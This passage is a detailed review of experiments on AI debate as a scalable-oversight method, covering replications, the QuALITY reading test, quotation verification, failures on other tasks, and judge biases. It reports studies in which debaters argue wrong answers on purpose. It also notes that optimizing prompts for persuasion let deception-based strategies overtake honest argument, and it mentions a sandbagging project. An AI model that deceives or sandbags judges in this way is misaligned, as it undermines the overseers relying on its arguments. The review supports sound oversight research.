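The closest thing to a direct replication is a student project posted on the Effective Altruism Forum. Fleming's *Replicating Increased Truthfulness with AI Debate* used the original team's code with GPT-4 Turbo in every role, 40 questions, and a single draft of each argument. The run took about four hours. Fleming predicted that debate would raise judge accuracy by at least 20% over direct answering.

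| | Khan and colleagues, model judge | Khan and colleagues, human judges | Fleming, model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 48% | 60% | 40% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% | 65% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% | 82.5% |
| Judge reads the story | 92.5% | Not measured | 85% |

The prediction held easily. Debate improved accuracy by 42.5 points over direct answering, with a margin of error of about 19 points. The 40% score for direct answering is probably low by chance, since guessing would give 50%, but debate still beat guessing by more than 30 points.

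The consultancy figure in the table differs from the 57.5% average Fleming published. The judge was right 39 times out of 40 with an honest adviser and 13 times out of 40 with a dishonest one, which makes 52 out of 80, or 65%. Correcting the error cuts debate's advantage over consultancy from 25 points to 17.5. The margin of error is about 14 points, so the advantage is probably real but could be small.

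Fleming's judge scored 75% when it could question the debaters, and he suggested that questioning helps only when debaters are more heavily optimised. That score differs from the one for ordinary debate by three of the 40 test questions, far too few to support his suggestion. Khan and colleagues had found that questioning by a model judge lowered accuracy on their set of 400 questions, even with best-of-16 debaters.

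The rerun differed from the original mainly in its size and in omitting best-of-16. ucl-dark's *LLM Debate*, the original team's code release, has one script for a minimal test, which Fleming used, and another that reproduces the published model results with best-of-16. His run had only one level of debater skill, so he could confirm that debate helps a model judge but could not test whether more persuasive debaters help more. His debaters scored higher without selection than the originals did with it, but a sample of 40 has a margin of error of about 12 points, so this is not evidence against the trend.

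### Tests with newer models

*Debate with Sandbagging*, a project from an AI safety training course, comes closest to repeating the persuasiveness test with newer models. It reports higher judge accuracy with GPT-5 mini as the debater than with GPT-4.1 mini, which also served as the judge. But it used only 15 questions and a single run, so one changed verdict would move accuracy by almost 7 percentage points. It also compared only two debaters and assumed that the stronger model was more persuasive.

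Reedi, Gaven and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization*, ran a much larger experiment with Qwen2.5, a family of open models from Alibaba. They changed only the debaters' instructions. They started with 35 short prompts, including "You use logical deduction to win debates" and "You lie". In each of 20 generations, they held a tournament, generally kept the more successful half of the prompts, and had a model write new variants. In a run with the smallest model, a prompt's Elo rating correlated strongly with judge accuracy on separate test questions (r = 0.892).

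This agrees with the 2024 trend, but the correlation is less impressive than it looks, partly because the test set had only ten questions. The population also included strategies that the researchers made deliberately inept by keeping the worst performers and discarding the best. Adding very bad debaters can produce a high correlation even if persuasiveness makes little difference among competent ones. In another run, with 100 questions, strategies based on deception overtook those based on rational argument in the last two generations. Reedi and colleagues warn against optimising for persuasion alone, because it can encourage deception.

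Other studies use parts of the method to study different questions. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) uses the same win rate and a similar rating to compare debaters arguing for and against their own views. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025) includes debates on QuALITY but bases its design on Kenton and colleagues' study. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* replaces selection with training.

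### Direct replications and extensions

Only the advantage of debate for model judges has been directly replicated by an outside team, and that replication was small. Studies with their own code, including Kenton and colleagues' hidden-text debates and Radhakrishnan's, also support the advantage over direct answering, though the size of the gain varies widely. For human judges, the original team's preliminary experiments found the advantage over consultancy again on new questions, but with the same group of judges. No outside team appears to have repeated the human trial, which took more than a thousand hours of paid work.

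Most of the evidence for the persuasiveness trend comes from the original tournament. The later studies that agree with it used different models, prompts or measures of skill, and the 2023 study that found no strong trend also differed in several ways. The released code includes the tournament, so another team could run it with current models. The most informative test would hold the language model fixed, vary only the number of drafts, and use a capable selector other than the judge.

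The replications all used the QuALITY comprehension task, as the original study did, so even a successful one would support the result only for that kind of task. In the conference proceedings abstract, Khan and colleagues write that debate "consistently helps both non-expert models and humans answer questions". Another version of the abstract more accurately begins the same sentence with "On the QuALITY comprehension task".

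## How the QuALITY reading test shapes debate results

Pang and colleagues designed QuALITY around questions that careful readers answer correctly and hurried readers get wrong. Khan and colleagues kept the questions with the clearest contrast between the two groups and hid the stories from the judge. Without help, the judge is then close to guessing, while almost anyone who reads the story can answer correctly. This gives debate nearly as much room to improve accuracy as a two-answer test allows. Much of the gain from debate seems to come from the quotations from the story. When researchers removed the arguments and left only the quotations, a model judge became more accurate.

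### Writing and testing the questions

About three-quarters of the 381 texts are stories from Project Gutenberg, an online library of public-domain books. Most are science fiction, and most date from the 1950s to the 1970s. The rest are nonfiction, mainly articles from the magazine *Slate*. Pang and colleagues limited the texts to 6,000 words, so they cut about 40% of the Gutenberg stories short.

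The 22 question writers were freelancers, most with degrees or professional experience in literature or teaching. Two writers read each text, and each wrote ten questions with four possible answers. They earned bonuses for questions that hurried readers got wrong and careful readers got right.

Crowd workers then tested every question in two ways. In the timed test, five workers saw the question and the answers, had 40 seconds to skim or search the text, and then had another five seconds to choose. In the untimed test, three or five workers read the whole text before answering. They also judged whether each question had a single best answer, how much of the text a reader needed, and which wrong answer was the most tempting (the "best distractor").

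QuALITY has 6,737 questions. Half form a hard subset, which most timed readers got wrong. When new readers answered a sample without time pressure, their majority vote was right on 97.0% of the easy questions and 89.1% of the hard ones.

### What the five filters do

Khan and colleagues used only the Gutenberg stories so that real-world knowledge would not help the judge. They then applied five filters.

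| A question stays if | What this removes | Likely effect on debate's measured gain |
|---|---|---|
| Every untimed reader chose the correct answer | Questions on which careful readers disagree | Larger, because a well-informed judge can score higher |
| Fewer than half of the timed readers chose it | Questions that a quick skim or a good guess settles | Larger, because a judge without help scores lower |
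| Every untimed reader found it answerable and unambiguous | Vague or arguable questions | Larger, because a well-informed judge can score higher |
| Readers' average rating for "context required" is at least 1.5 | Questions that a sentence or two settles | Probably smaller, because one quotation is less likely to be enough |
| The writer's answer matches the official one | Probable labelling mistakes | Slightly larger |

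The context filter is the only one that clearly makes the debaters' job harder, and it is weak. If the ratings run from 1 for "a sentence or two" to 4 for "most or all" of the text, a question passes when two readers out of three choose 2. Readers also hardly agreed on how much context a question needed, scoring 0.12 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

Luck also affects the other filters, because each depends on so few readers. A question that 80% of careful readers would answer correctly has a 51% chance of passing the first filter if three people read it, and a 33% chance if five do. A question that half of hurried readers would answer correctly passes the timed filter half the time. The surviving questions are therefore probably a little harder for careful readers, and a little easier for hurried ones, than their test results suggest.

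The *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* gives a rough idea of how much the filters matter. Radhakrishnan trained on 1,586 questions and tested on 500. Together, that is the size of QuALITY's development set, one of the dataset's three parts, so he probably applied none of the filters. His judge scored 67% without a debate, while GPT-4 Turbo scored 48% on Khan and colleagues' filtered questions.

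If the ceiling is the 93.5% that human readers scored on the full dataset, Radhakrishnan's debates had 26.5 points of room for improvement and the later study had 44.5. Closing 62% of the gap, as the later study did, would have added about 16 points in Radhakrishnan's debates instead of 28. The actual gains were about 6 points before training and 11 after it. The smaller room for improvement could therefore explain a good part of the difference in results, but not all of it. The judges were also different models, which may be part of why the room for improvement differed.

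### The quotation checker

Khan and colleagues point out that when the judge can't see the story, a debater with the wrong answer could make up a version of events in which that answer is true. To prevent this, debaters place quotations between special tags. Software checks whether each quotation exactly matches text in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization, and marks it as verified or unverified. Judges are told to trust only verified quotations, although model judges sometimes believed unverified ones anyway.

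The software checks only whether the quoted words appear in the story, so an honest quotation fails if it contains a small copying error. Misleading quotations can pass because the software doesn't check who is speaking, whether the speaker is lying, or whether the next sentence reverses the meaning. The misleading lines about isotopes passed this way in the debate about Teena.

### Quotations without arguments

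Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations mattered by running debates and consultancies with only quotations, with only arguments, and with both. GPT-4 Turbo played every role, with best-of-16 selection.

In both protocols, the judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with arguments and quotations together. Without a checker, the side with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was most accurate, by a wide margin, with quotations alone. Any free text seems to have helped the wrong side more than the right one. Khan and colleagues still used both arguments and quotations in their main experiments, because the combination is more natural to read and closer to how people use language models.

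Kenton and colleagues concluded that verified quotations contribute more to the judge's accuracy on QuALITY than argument does. They also doubted that people overseeing much stronger AI systems would have such a convenient tool. Elasky and colleagues drew a similar conclusion after finding that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, which suggests that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than checking the answer better.

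Elasky and colleagues' comparison is weaker evidence than the quotation experiment, which changed only what the debaters could write. The best-known null results with a visible story come from the 2022 human experiments, which also differed from the later studies in their debaters, judges and rules.

Other findings support the retrieval explanation. In the single-turn human experiment by Parrish and colleagues, workers who said they read the snippets were significantly more accurate than those who didn't, while reading the arguments made no significant difference. Of the 16 human judges who answered a survey by Khan and colleagues, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 26% of the debates that human judges got wrong, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations, so the honest debater had little to retrieve.

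Kenton and colleagues found that every model judge they tested, including the weakest, did better when given the source text than when given a debate about it. A weak judge might have gained more from the debate than from the text if the arguments had guided it through difficult reasoning, but on these tasks debate only partly made up for not reading the text.

### Why the opponent still matters

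In the 2023 human experiment by Michael and colleagues, judges were more accurate after debate than after consultancy, even though debaters revealed less of the story on average (3.5%) than advisers did (5.8%). Retrieval alone therefore doesn't explain debate's advantage. The advantage seems to depend on who chooses the quotations, since a dishonest adviser can leave out the decisive passage.

Michael and colleagues suggest that having an opponent also makes a debater's claims more believable. If one debater says that something happened in the story and the other doesn't dispute it, the judge can reasonably accept it without a quotation. An adviser has no opponent to dispute false claims, and so has to quote more. This would be a benefit of argument, but they offer it as a hypothesis to explain the quotation counts and did not test it separately.

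Pang and colleagues found that retrieval doesn't seem to be enough to answer QuALITY questions. They used the correct answer as a search query, selected the sentences that matched it most closely, up to 300 words, and gave these to a second model. The best model chose the right answer from four options 78.3% of the time, about 15 points below human readers. They concluded that the questions require reasoning over the full passage.

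That conclusion is now a weak argument about debate. The models were from 2021, and the best one scored only 55.4% when given excerpts found by searching for the question. The search also picked sentences that resembled the answer, whereas a debater can pick sentences that prove it. The success of quotations alone suggests that a modern judge may need much less of the story when the quotations are well chosen.

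When GPT-4 Turbo is the judge, most of debate's benefit on QuALITY probably comes from having two debaters search the text for evidence supporting opposing answers. This is less certain for human judges. The evidence for them consists of what they said they relied on and experiments in which they could see the story.

### Guessing from the answers

Readers can sometimes spot wrong answers without the text, for example because they are less specific or less plausible than the right one. Pang and colleagues trained models on questions and answers without the texts. The best of these scored 43.3% on the full dataset and 38.2% on the hard subset, compared with 25% for random guessing on either. Simple word matching was not the clue, since choosing the answer that shared the most words with the text scored only 26.6%.

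Radhakrishnan's judge chose correctly between two answers 67% of the time without seeing any arguments, and training it on other QuALITY questions did not improve that score. So it was probably already using general knowledge and a sense of what sounds plausible, rather than missing a simple trick that training could teach.

Guessing is much less of a problem with the filtered questions. GPT-4 Turbo scored 48% on them, no better than chance. Human judges scored 60%, so the questions may still contain a small clue for people. Michael and colleagues' judges were even less sure, with starting probabilities between 35% and 65% in 97% of debates.

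Guessable questions raise the scores of judges who get no help, which makes the gain from debate look smaller. They can also make debate's absolute accuracy look more impressive than it is. A score of 78% after a debate means less if the same judge could have scored 67% by reading only the answers.

### Stories and answers that models may remember

The QuALITY stories from Project Gutenberg are free to download, so many language models were probably trained on them. Michael and colleagues thought this likely for GPT-4. This did no harm in their experiment because GPT-4 only debated and was given the story anyway, but they warned that an AI judge might answer from memory.

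The questions are public too. Pang and colleagues withheld the test set answers, but researchers need answers to measure judge accuracy, so Khan and colleagues, Kenton and colleagues, Michael and colleagues, and Radhakrishnan all used questions whose answers were available. A model trained since then may have seen a story, its questions and the correct answers.

Khan and colleagues used direct answering partly to check whether the judge remembered the answers. GPT-4 Turbo scored 48%, which gives no sign that it did. That result doesn't carry over to newer models, so each study needs to repeat the check with its own judge.

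The check could also miss cases where a judge doesn't recognise a story from a short question but recalls it after reading several verified quotations. The judge's accuracy when answering directly would then stay near 50%, and the researchers would credit the debate with knowledge that the judge already had. None of the results above shows that this happened. Using stories written after the judge's training would rule it out and also solve the problem of leaked answers.

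### Disputed answers

Some of QuALITY's official answers are doubtful. The question writer's answer differed from the readers' majority answer on about 4% of the questions Pang and colleagues collected. Filtering reduces this problem but doesn't eliminate it. Michael and colleagues used only questions that every untimed reader had answered correctly. Even so, when asked after each session whether the official answer was right, debaters called it ambiguous or arguable 10% of the time and probably or definitely wrong 3% of the time.

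Michael and colleagues estimated that even a perfect judge would score about 92.5%, counting each ambiguous answer as a coin toss. Judges of human debates scored 84%, which is 8.5 points below that ceiling and 16 points below a perfect score. The estimate is rough because the raters had just spent an hour or more arguing for one side, which may have affected their opinion of the answer. A judge could also score above 92.5% by guessing what the question writer had in mind.

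The leaderboard rewarded judges for choosing the official answer, so they had good reason to consider what the question writer intended. Michael and colleagues told all participants how QuALITY's questions were created, and acknowledged that debates over flawed questions became debates about the writer's intentions. When a real user asks an ambiguous question, the debate needs to address what that user meant, which this experiment didn't test.

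Bad questions explain few of the failures. Among the sessions that judges got wrong, they contributed to 13% of debates (about three) and 4% of consultancies (about one). Doubtful answers limit accuracy under every protocol, so they are more likely to hide some of debate's advantage than to create it.

### From four answers to two

QuALITY's questions have four answers, but debate researchers usually keep only the correct one and one wrong one. Random guessing then scores 50% instead of 25%, and the largest possible gain over guessing falls from 75 points to 50. Radhakrishnan expected judges choosing among four answers to be less accurate overall but to improve more over some baselines. He also noted that with four arguments, the judge would probably see much more of the passage.

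The choice of wrong answer also matters. Khan and colleagues and Michael and colleagues used the best distractor, which gives the dishonest debater a plausible answer to defend. In their single-turn experiment, Parrish and colleagues dropped any question without a sufficiently tempting wrong answer. Kenton and colleagues reused Khan and colleagues' QuALITY questions, but for other multiple-choice datasets they generally picked a wrong answer at random. A random wrong answer is often easier to reject, with or without a debate. Part of any difference between QuALITY and those datasets may therefore come from the wrong answers rather than the subject.

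A two-answer question also lets the judge decide by elimination. One answer must be right, so a judge who catches one debater in a decisive error can choose the other's answer. This reasoning can fail outside a test, where both answers may be wrong.

### Why researchers still use hidden stories

Khan and colleagues recommend QuALITY for debate research for practical reasons. A story of about 7,000 tokens contains enough material for both sides to quote over several rounds. Researchers can use readers' ratings to remove questions that no debate could settle. The best distractor is plausible enough that models seldom stop defending it, whereas on many other datasets they concede. Khan and colleagues had already tried debate on tasks where nothing was hidden from the judge, with little success.

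The large gains on QuALITY don't indicate how often debate would help on tasks chosen at random, because researchers chose QuALITY as a task on which debate works. That choice is sensible when the aim is to improve debate, since researchers can't learn much about word limits or prompts from debates that never help the judge.

Hiding the text also creates a clear difference between debaters and judge, because the judge can't solve the problem alone. Researchers can use the most capable model available as the judge, and can hide the text from better models as they appear. If they rely on a capability gap instead, they have to find a judge that is weaker than the debaters but still able to follow their arguments. Radhakrishnan thought that capability gaps would probably be more relevant eventually, but that hidden-text experiments might show similar dynamics and were more likely to work with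 the models of 2023.

The supply of stories limits experiments with human judges. A person who judges one question about a story learns some of its plot, so Khan and colleagues never used the same story twice with their human judges. The parts of QuALITY with public answers contain 204 Gutenberg stories, and the researchers had 200 usable questions for people. More human experiments on this scale would need new judges or new stories.

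Michael and colleagues note that the source is much too long to fit into the debate, as it would be for a question that depends on a large scientific literature. In this respect, QuALITY resembles the problem debate is meant to solve. A gain on QuALITY is good evidence that opposing debaters can find the few passages a judge needs, provided the judge has a reliable way to check them.

It is much weaker evidence that a judge can evaluate reasoning beyond its own ability, since the judge often lacked only access to the story. Khan and colleagues add that a stronger model may have learned things in training that it can't trace to any source, so it would have nothing to quote. They suggest that debates about mathematics might need simulators, and debates about physics might need experimental data, in place of the quotation checker.

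Failure on QuALITY would also be informative if the debaters were competent. The evidence is in the text, quoting a few hundred words is often enough, and software can confirm that the quotes are genuine. A protocol that can't help a judge under those conditions is unlikely to do better where the evidence is scattered, disputed or impossible to quote.

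## Debate beyond reading comprehension: ten benchmarks, then nine tasks

Before settling on QuALITY, Khan and colleagues tried debate on ten benchmarks where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate beat ordinary prompting on only one of them. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind ran a much larger experiment on nine tasks, and again found little or no gain from debate when the judge had the same information as the debaters.

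### Ten benchmarks with nothing hidden

In the first set of pilots, GPT-4 played both debaters and the judge. The judge was no weaker than the debaters, so the pilots tested whether a model can answer more accurately by arguing with itself. The benchmarks included MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from many school and university subjects.

Debate outperformed the best of four methods of prompting a single GPT-4 only on TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions. The four methods were asking the question directly, showing the model five worked examples, telling it to reason step by step, and telling it to plan before solving.

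In that comparison, debate had to beat all four kinds of prompting to win a benchmark. If all five methods were equally good, each would come first on about two of the ten benchmarks, so debate's single win isn't far below what chance would produce. The pilots are better evidence that debate brought no general improvement than that it did harm.

Khan and colleagues suspected that the questions were too easy, since GPT-4 scored above 70% on all ten benchmarks when asked directly. They then tried GPQA, a set of very difficult biology, physics and chemistry questions written by experts. GPT-4 scored below 40% on these even with worked examples and step-by-step reasoning. Debate did not help either, because the debaters didn't know enough to make a persuasive case. This was an informal observation without published figures, but it suggests that questions must be hard enough for the judge to need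 help and easy enough for the debaters to provide it. Few questions meet both conditions when one model plays every role.

A weaker judge should widen that range, so the researchers next had GPT-4 debate in front of Claude 2, a less capable model. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better after a debate than when answering alone. The researchers guessed that Claude 2 was too poor at weighing arguments, and recommended trying again with the next generation of models, especially on GPQA.

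### The nine tasks

Kenton and colleagues objected to relying on hidden text. Superhuman AI will probably differ from people in reasoning, creativity and factual knowledge as well as in what it has read, so they wanted experiments to include those differences. Carro and colleagues repeated the argument in 2026. Kenton's team at DeepMind chose three tasks with a hidden text, five text-only tasks with nothing hidden, and one with images.

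| Task | Questions | What only the debaters see |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Comprehension of long stories | The story |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles | The article |
| GPQA with explanations | Expert-written science questions | An expert's explanation of the correct answer |
| GPQA | The same kind of question, without the explanation | Nothing |
| MMLU | School and university exam questions | Nothing |
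| GSM8KQA | School mathematics problems | Nothing |
| PrOntoQA | Artificial logic puzzles | Nothing |
| TruthfulQA | Questions that invite common misconceptions | Nothing |
| MMMU | University-level questions with images | Nothing |

Every question had two possible answers. For GSM8KQA, a model wrote 32 short programs to solve each problem. The researchers ran them, then used one that gave the right number as the correct answer and one that gave a wrong number as the false answer. In one problem, Joy reads 8 pages in 20 minutes, and the task is to find how many hours she needs to read 120 pages. A judge who can work out the answer, five hours, can check both programs without a debate. For PrOntoQA, the correct answer was a valid chain of reasoning, and the false one was the same chain with "is" and "is not" swapped.

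The debaters were two copies of Gemini Pro 1.5, then one of Google's best models. The judges were Gemini Pro 1.5 and three weaker models: Gemini Pro 1.0, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B, a small open model. Debates kept the earlier study's three rounds and 150-word limit, but each debater wrote only four drafts per turn, and Gemini Pro 1.5 picked the most persuasive. The judge then gave its answer without written reasoning.

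The researchers compared debate with direct answering and with consultancy, running each consultancy twice so that the adviser argued once for each answer. On the hidden-text tasks they also tested a judge who could read the text. They separately analyzed debaters and advisers who chose their own side. The study used 128 questions per task and about five million model calls.

### Results by task type

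On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate after a debate than after consultancy or when they answered directly. Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, was the exception and did no better with a debate than alone. The advantage that Khan and colleagues found on QuALITY therefore extends to other hidden texts and other models.

However, the two new text-based tasks, BoolQ and GPQA with explanations, are easier for the judge than QuALITY. Models already know many of the facts in BoolQ. One published example asks whether the cystic duct is the same as the common bile duct, which a judge might know without reading the article. The debater arguing that they are the same quoted the article's statement that the common bile duct forms where the cystic duct joins another duct, and claimed that this made the cystic duct part of the common bile duct. On GPQA with explanations, the debater with the wrong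 answer must argue from a text that explains why the other answer is right.

When no information was hidden from the judge, debate still beat consultancy on the text-only tasks, but it had no consistent advantage over direct answering. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), the difference for Gemini Pro 1.0 was not significant (p = 0.1), and the weakest and strongest judges did worse with debate. GPT-3.5's gain would not be significant after a Bonferroni correction for testing four judges, which requires p < 0.0125.

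These null results are more informative than the size of each task suggests, because the researchers combined the five text-only tasks, for a total of 640 questions. If judges are right about 70% of the time, the margin of error for the difference between two protocols is about five points, and somewhat less when both protocols use the same questions, as they did here. The study could easily have missed a gain of two or three points, but not one as large as the 28 points on QuALITY. A combined figure can also hide a gain on one task that is offset by a loss on another.

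Consultancy is a weak baseline because the adviser must defend the wrong answer half the time, so beating it adds little evidence for debate. Elasky and colleagues also note that debate's lead over consultancy was smaller than in earlier work.

On the image task, Gemini Pro 1.5 was the only model that could read the pictures, so it judged debates between copies of itself. Debate and direct answering did not differ significantly there, but this result is not evidence about judges weaker than the debaters. Kenton and colleagues report in their main text that debate significantly beat consultancy on this task, but they treat it as an exception in an appendix.

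### Changes that made little difference

The DeepMind team varied the setup to see whether a different design would make debate work better. Several of the changes were similar to ones in the earlier study.

| Change | Khan and colleagues, on QuALITY | Kenton and colleagues, on all task types |
|---|---|---|
| More rounds | No gain for debate, and weaker judges got worse; consultancy improved | No significant effect on debate or consultancy |
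| Choosing from more drafts | More persuasive debaters and more accurate judges | More persuasive debaters, but no significant gain in accuracy |
| Worked examples for the judge | A gain of 6 points for GPT-4 Turbo; GPT-3.5 Turbo got worse | No significant improvement |
| Step-by-step reasoning by the judge | Training GPT-3.5 Turbo to imitate human reasoning lowered its accuracy | No consistent benefit, and sometimes harm |

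Letting the second debater read the first one's latest argument before replying also made no difference, and running every debate in both answer orders did not change average accuracy.

Extra rounds had no effect, which fits poorly with the theory that debaters expose each other's errors by replying. Kenton and colleagues called this a mildly negative sign, but thought that trained debaters might learn to use later rounds better.

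They said the same of the result on drafts, because choosing the most persuasive draft is an easier substitute for training a debater to win. But the DeepMind team couldn't get from Gemini the probabilities that Khan and colleagues had used to score drafts, so they showed the model all four drafts side by side and asked for the most persuasive. The cruder selection method and fewer drafts (Khan and colleagues used up to 32) could both have weakened the effect.

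When Gemma 7B received six worked examples before judging a debate, it failed to give usable answers on three of the tasks, probably because the prompt had become too long. Khan and colleagues had found that two to four examples were enough for strong judges, and that adding more either didn't help or made results worse.

The result on step-by-step reasoning surprised the researchers, since such prompting usually helps models with difficult questions. They suggested that a weak judge who works through the problem alone may disregard better reasoning from the debaters. If so, step-by-step reasoning should do more harm after a debate than in direct answering, where the judge has no debaters' reasoning to disregard. Khan and colleagues explained their own result differently. They thought that deliberation is difficult for models, and that learning to copy human reasoning keeps models from finding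 a more efficient way to deliberate.

### Why debater skill mattered less

Kenton and colleagues also tested whether more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, as they had in the QuALITY tournament. They compared five debaters: Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0, Gemini Pro 1.5 with one draft, and Gemini Pro 1.5 with four drafts. On the hidden-text tasks, judges were more accurate when the debaters had higher ratings. On tasks without hidden text, the debaters' ratings and the judges' scores were both closer together, and there was no clear trend. The honest side's advantage did not clearly grow with the debaters' skill either.

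The researchers' explanation is that judges depend on the debaters for information when they can't see the text. A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose a judge follows the arguments on a share *f* of the questions and answers the rest from its own knowledge. On the rest, a debater who defends each side equally often wins half the time, however well it argues. If it wins a share *w* of the questions on which the judge listens, its overall win rate is

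½ + *f*(*w* − ½)

A debater who wins 70% of the time against some opponent when the judge always listens will win only 56% if the judge listens to three debates in ten. In the DeepMind ratings, this shrinks the gap between the two debaters from 184 points to 52. Accuracy changes less as well, because on most questions it depends on what the judge already knows. (The DeepMind formula divides rating differences by 500, whereas Khan and colleagues divided by 400, so the same number of points means a smaller difference in skill in the later study.)

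The test also gave debaters little chance to help the judge. The main judge, Gemini Pro 1.5, was at least as capable as every debater. Results were broadly similar with Gemini Pro 1.0 as the judge, but only two of the five debaters, both versions of Gemini Pro 1.5, were stronger than that model. Each debater gave only an opening argument.

The sample was also small, with 512 debates between different debaters, or about 50 for each pair. A win rate based on 50 debates has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points, so the missing trend is weak evidence that skill makes no difference on mathematics or logic. It supports the researchers' more cautious conclusion that the QuALITY trend may not generalise robustly.

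### Are the judges to blame?

The DeepMind team remained optimistic about debate. They suspected that the usual training of language models prepares them better for answering questions directly than for judging debates carefully, because users mostly ask questions and developers choose training methods partly by how well models do on question-and-answer benchmarks. If they are right, the experiments underestimate debate because the models used as judges are bad at judging.

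Shah, Farquhar and Dragan (2024) read the results similarly in *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, listing three disappointments: judges did much worse with debate than when they could read the text, debate did not help weak judges who had the same information as the debaters, and evidence that stronger debaters help was limited. They blamed the judges, because the debaters' arguments seemed "quite good". The team planned to train model judges to be better stand-ins for human judges, and then to train the debaters.

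Kenton and colleagues read 24 debates that Gemini Pro 1.5 had judged wrongly, 12 from PrOntoQA and 12 from TruthfulQA. In 11 of the PrOntoQA debates, the judge had made a logical error, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw in the other side's argument. In the QuALITY failures, by contrast, the usual problem was that the honest debater chose poor quotations. The TruthfulQA failures were more varied. In six, the question was ambiguous and the dishonest debater had found a reading that suited its answer. In two the judge was inattentive, in two the honest debater argued poorly, in one the judge made a logical error, and one was impossible to settle without outside information. The judge in all 24 debates was as capable as the debaters, so these cases don't show how a weaker judge goes wrong.

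Training judges had also helped on QuALITY. Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on 569 examples from the human debates at New York University. When trained to give only the correct answer, without reasoning, it became as accurate as Claude 2.1, which was a better judge than the untrained GPT-3.5 Turbo. Radhakrishnan's judge had also improved with training, though his debaters were being trained at the same time.

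Both training results come from tasks with hidden information, and other findings fit less well with the explanation that judges merely lacked familiarity with debates. Six worked examples might have been expected to help such judges, but they didn't. Another possible explanation is that the debaters didn't know enough to argue well, as Khan and colleagues found on GPQA. Training the judges wouldn't fix that. One way to separate the two explanations is to give the same transcripts to human judges, a comparison that Kenton and colleagues recommended.

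### Memorized answers and poor prompts

A commenter on the forum version of *AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind*, osaid nasir, was considering repeating the experiments with Meta's Llama models and asked whether the team had checked that the test questions were missing from the models' training data. A judge that has memorized the answers gains nothing from a debate, so memorization could also produce a null result.

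A member of the team doubted that anyone had checked for memorization in depth, which would be hard to do, and said it should affect every protocol to a similar extent. They also argued that memorization couldn't be the main cause of the results. No protocol came close to 100% accuracy, so some questions were not memorized, and debate could have helped on those.

That reply rules out complete memorization but not partial memorization. Suppose a judge remembers half the answers and gets 60% of the rest right, for an overall score of 80%. If debate raises its accuracy on the unfamiliar questions by ten points, to 70%, the overall score rises by only five points, to 85%, which is close to the limit of what the study could detect.

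Comparing debate with consultancy gives a better argument against memorization. Judges did better after debate than after consultancy on these tasks. osaid nasir reasoned that a judge who had memorized the answers should do equally well after both, but mistakenly thought the team had found this. Since a dishonest consultant could mislead the judges, they were not simply reciting remembered answers. For GSM8KQA, the researchers had also generated the two programs themselves, so a judge could at most have remembered the number that the correct program should produce.

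The team member suspected that the prompts mattered more than memorization, which is plausible for two reasons. Kenton and colleagues adapted their prompts from Khan and colleagues, who had refined them on QuALITY by checking which versions won more debates. Khan and colleagues also warned that some prompt changes that worked for Claude models failed for GPT models, and the DeepMind debaters were Gemini models.

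For tasks with nothing hidden from the judge, the DeepMind team mostly just removed references to the article and its quotations from the prompts. They missed one reference, so a judge questioning an adviser about mathematics or logic still had instructions not to trust unverified quotes, although there was no text to quote. This mistake affected only consultancy, so it can't explain why debate failed to beat direct answering. But it suggests that the team had adapted the reading comprehension prompts without designing new ones for mathematics or logic.

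osaid nasir proposed using larger models to estimate how much better prompts could help. If a larger model with a mediocre prompt does at least as well as a smaller model with the best possible prompt, its score sets an upper limit on what better prompts could achieve. The trouble is that a larger judge also needs less help, so its score after a debate may rise for reasons unrelated to the prompt. Keeping the models fixed and writing new prompts for each task would be a more direct test.

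## Judges swayed by order, length and familiar style

Even a well-prompted judge may choose an answer because it comes first, because its defender wrote more, or because the writing resembles the judge's own. Researchers call these position bias, verbosity bias and self-preference bias. Each can make debate look better or worse than it is. The usual remedies mostly spread the errors evenly between right and wrong answers, but don't make the judge pay more attention to the arguments.

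### What a default answer does to the score

Suppose a judge picks the first answer by default on 20% of questions and is 70% accurate on the rest. If the correct answer always comes first, every default choice is right, and the judge scores

0.2 × 100% + 0.8 × 70% = 76%

If the order is random, only half of the default choices are right, and the score falls to 66% even though the judge weighs arguments equally well.

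Position bias can create or hide an advantage for debate if it is stronger in debate than in the baseline. Suppose this judge chooses by position on only 5% of questions when answering directly, and is again 70% accurate on the rest.

| | Correct answer always first | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answering (default on 5%) | 71.5% | 69% |
| Debate (default on 20%) | 76% | 66% |
| Apparent effect of debate | +4.5 points | −3 points |

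With a judge that favours second answers, always putting the correct answer first would make debate look 10.5 points worse than direct answering.

### Swapping the answers

Khan and colleagues had their model judges read each debate twice, with the answers in the opposite order the second time. A judge's accuracy could change dramatically when the order changed. GPT-3.5 Turbo was the judge most biased by answer order under every protocol. GPT-4 Turbo was about as biased as the human judges, except that people relied more on answer order when they had no debate or adviser. Those people were close to guessing anyway, so the bias had little effect on their accuracy.

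GPT-4 Turbo was less confident on average when swapping the order changed its verdict, but in a quarter of these cases its confidence was above 98%. The researchers had expected about 50% in all of them. Discarding low-confidence verdicts would therefore miss many that depend on the order.

Kenton and colleagues measured position bias by numbering the answers 1 and 2 and averaging the numbers the judge chose, so that an unbiased judge would average 1.5. The bias was often larger in debate than in the other protocols. But having the judge see every question in both orders, instead of one random order, did not change mean accuracy and made the results vary only slightly less. They concluded that randomizing the order is enough, which requires half as many judgments.

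The worked example shows how both findings can be true. If the judge sees both orders, each default choice is right once and wrong once, so the average is 66%, the same as with a random order. Experiments need to avoid a fixed order. Kenton and colleagues learned from the earlier team that the correct answer had come first whenever that team used a single order. Khan and colleagues' standard method avoids this problem by judging both orders.

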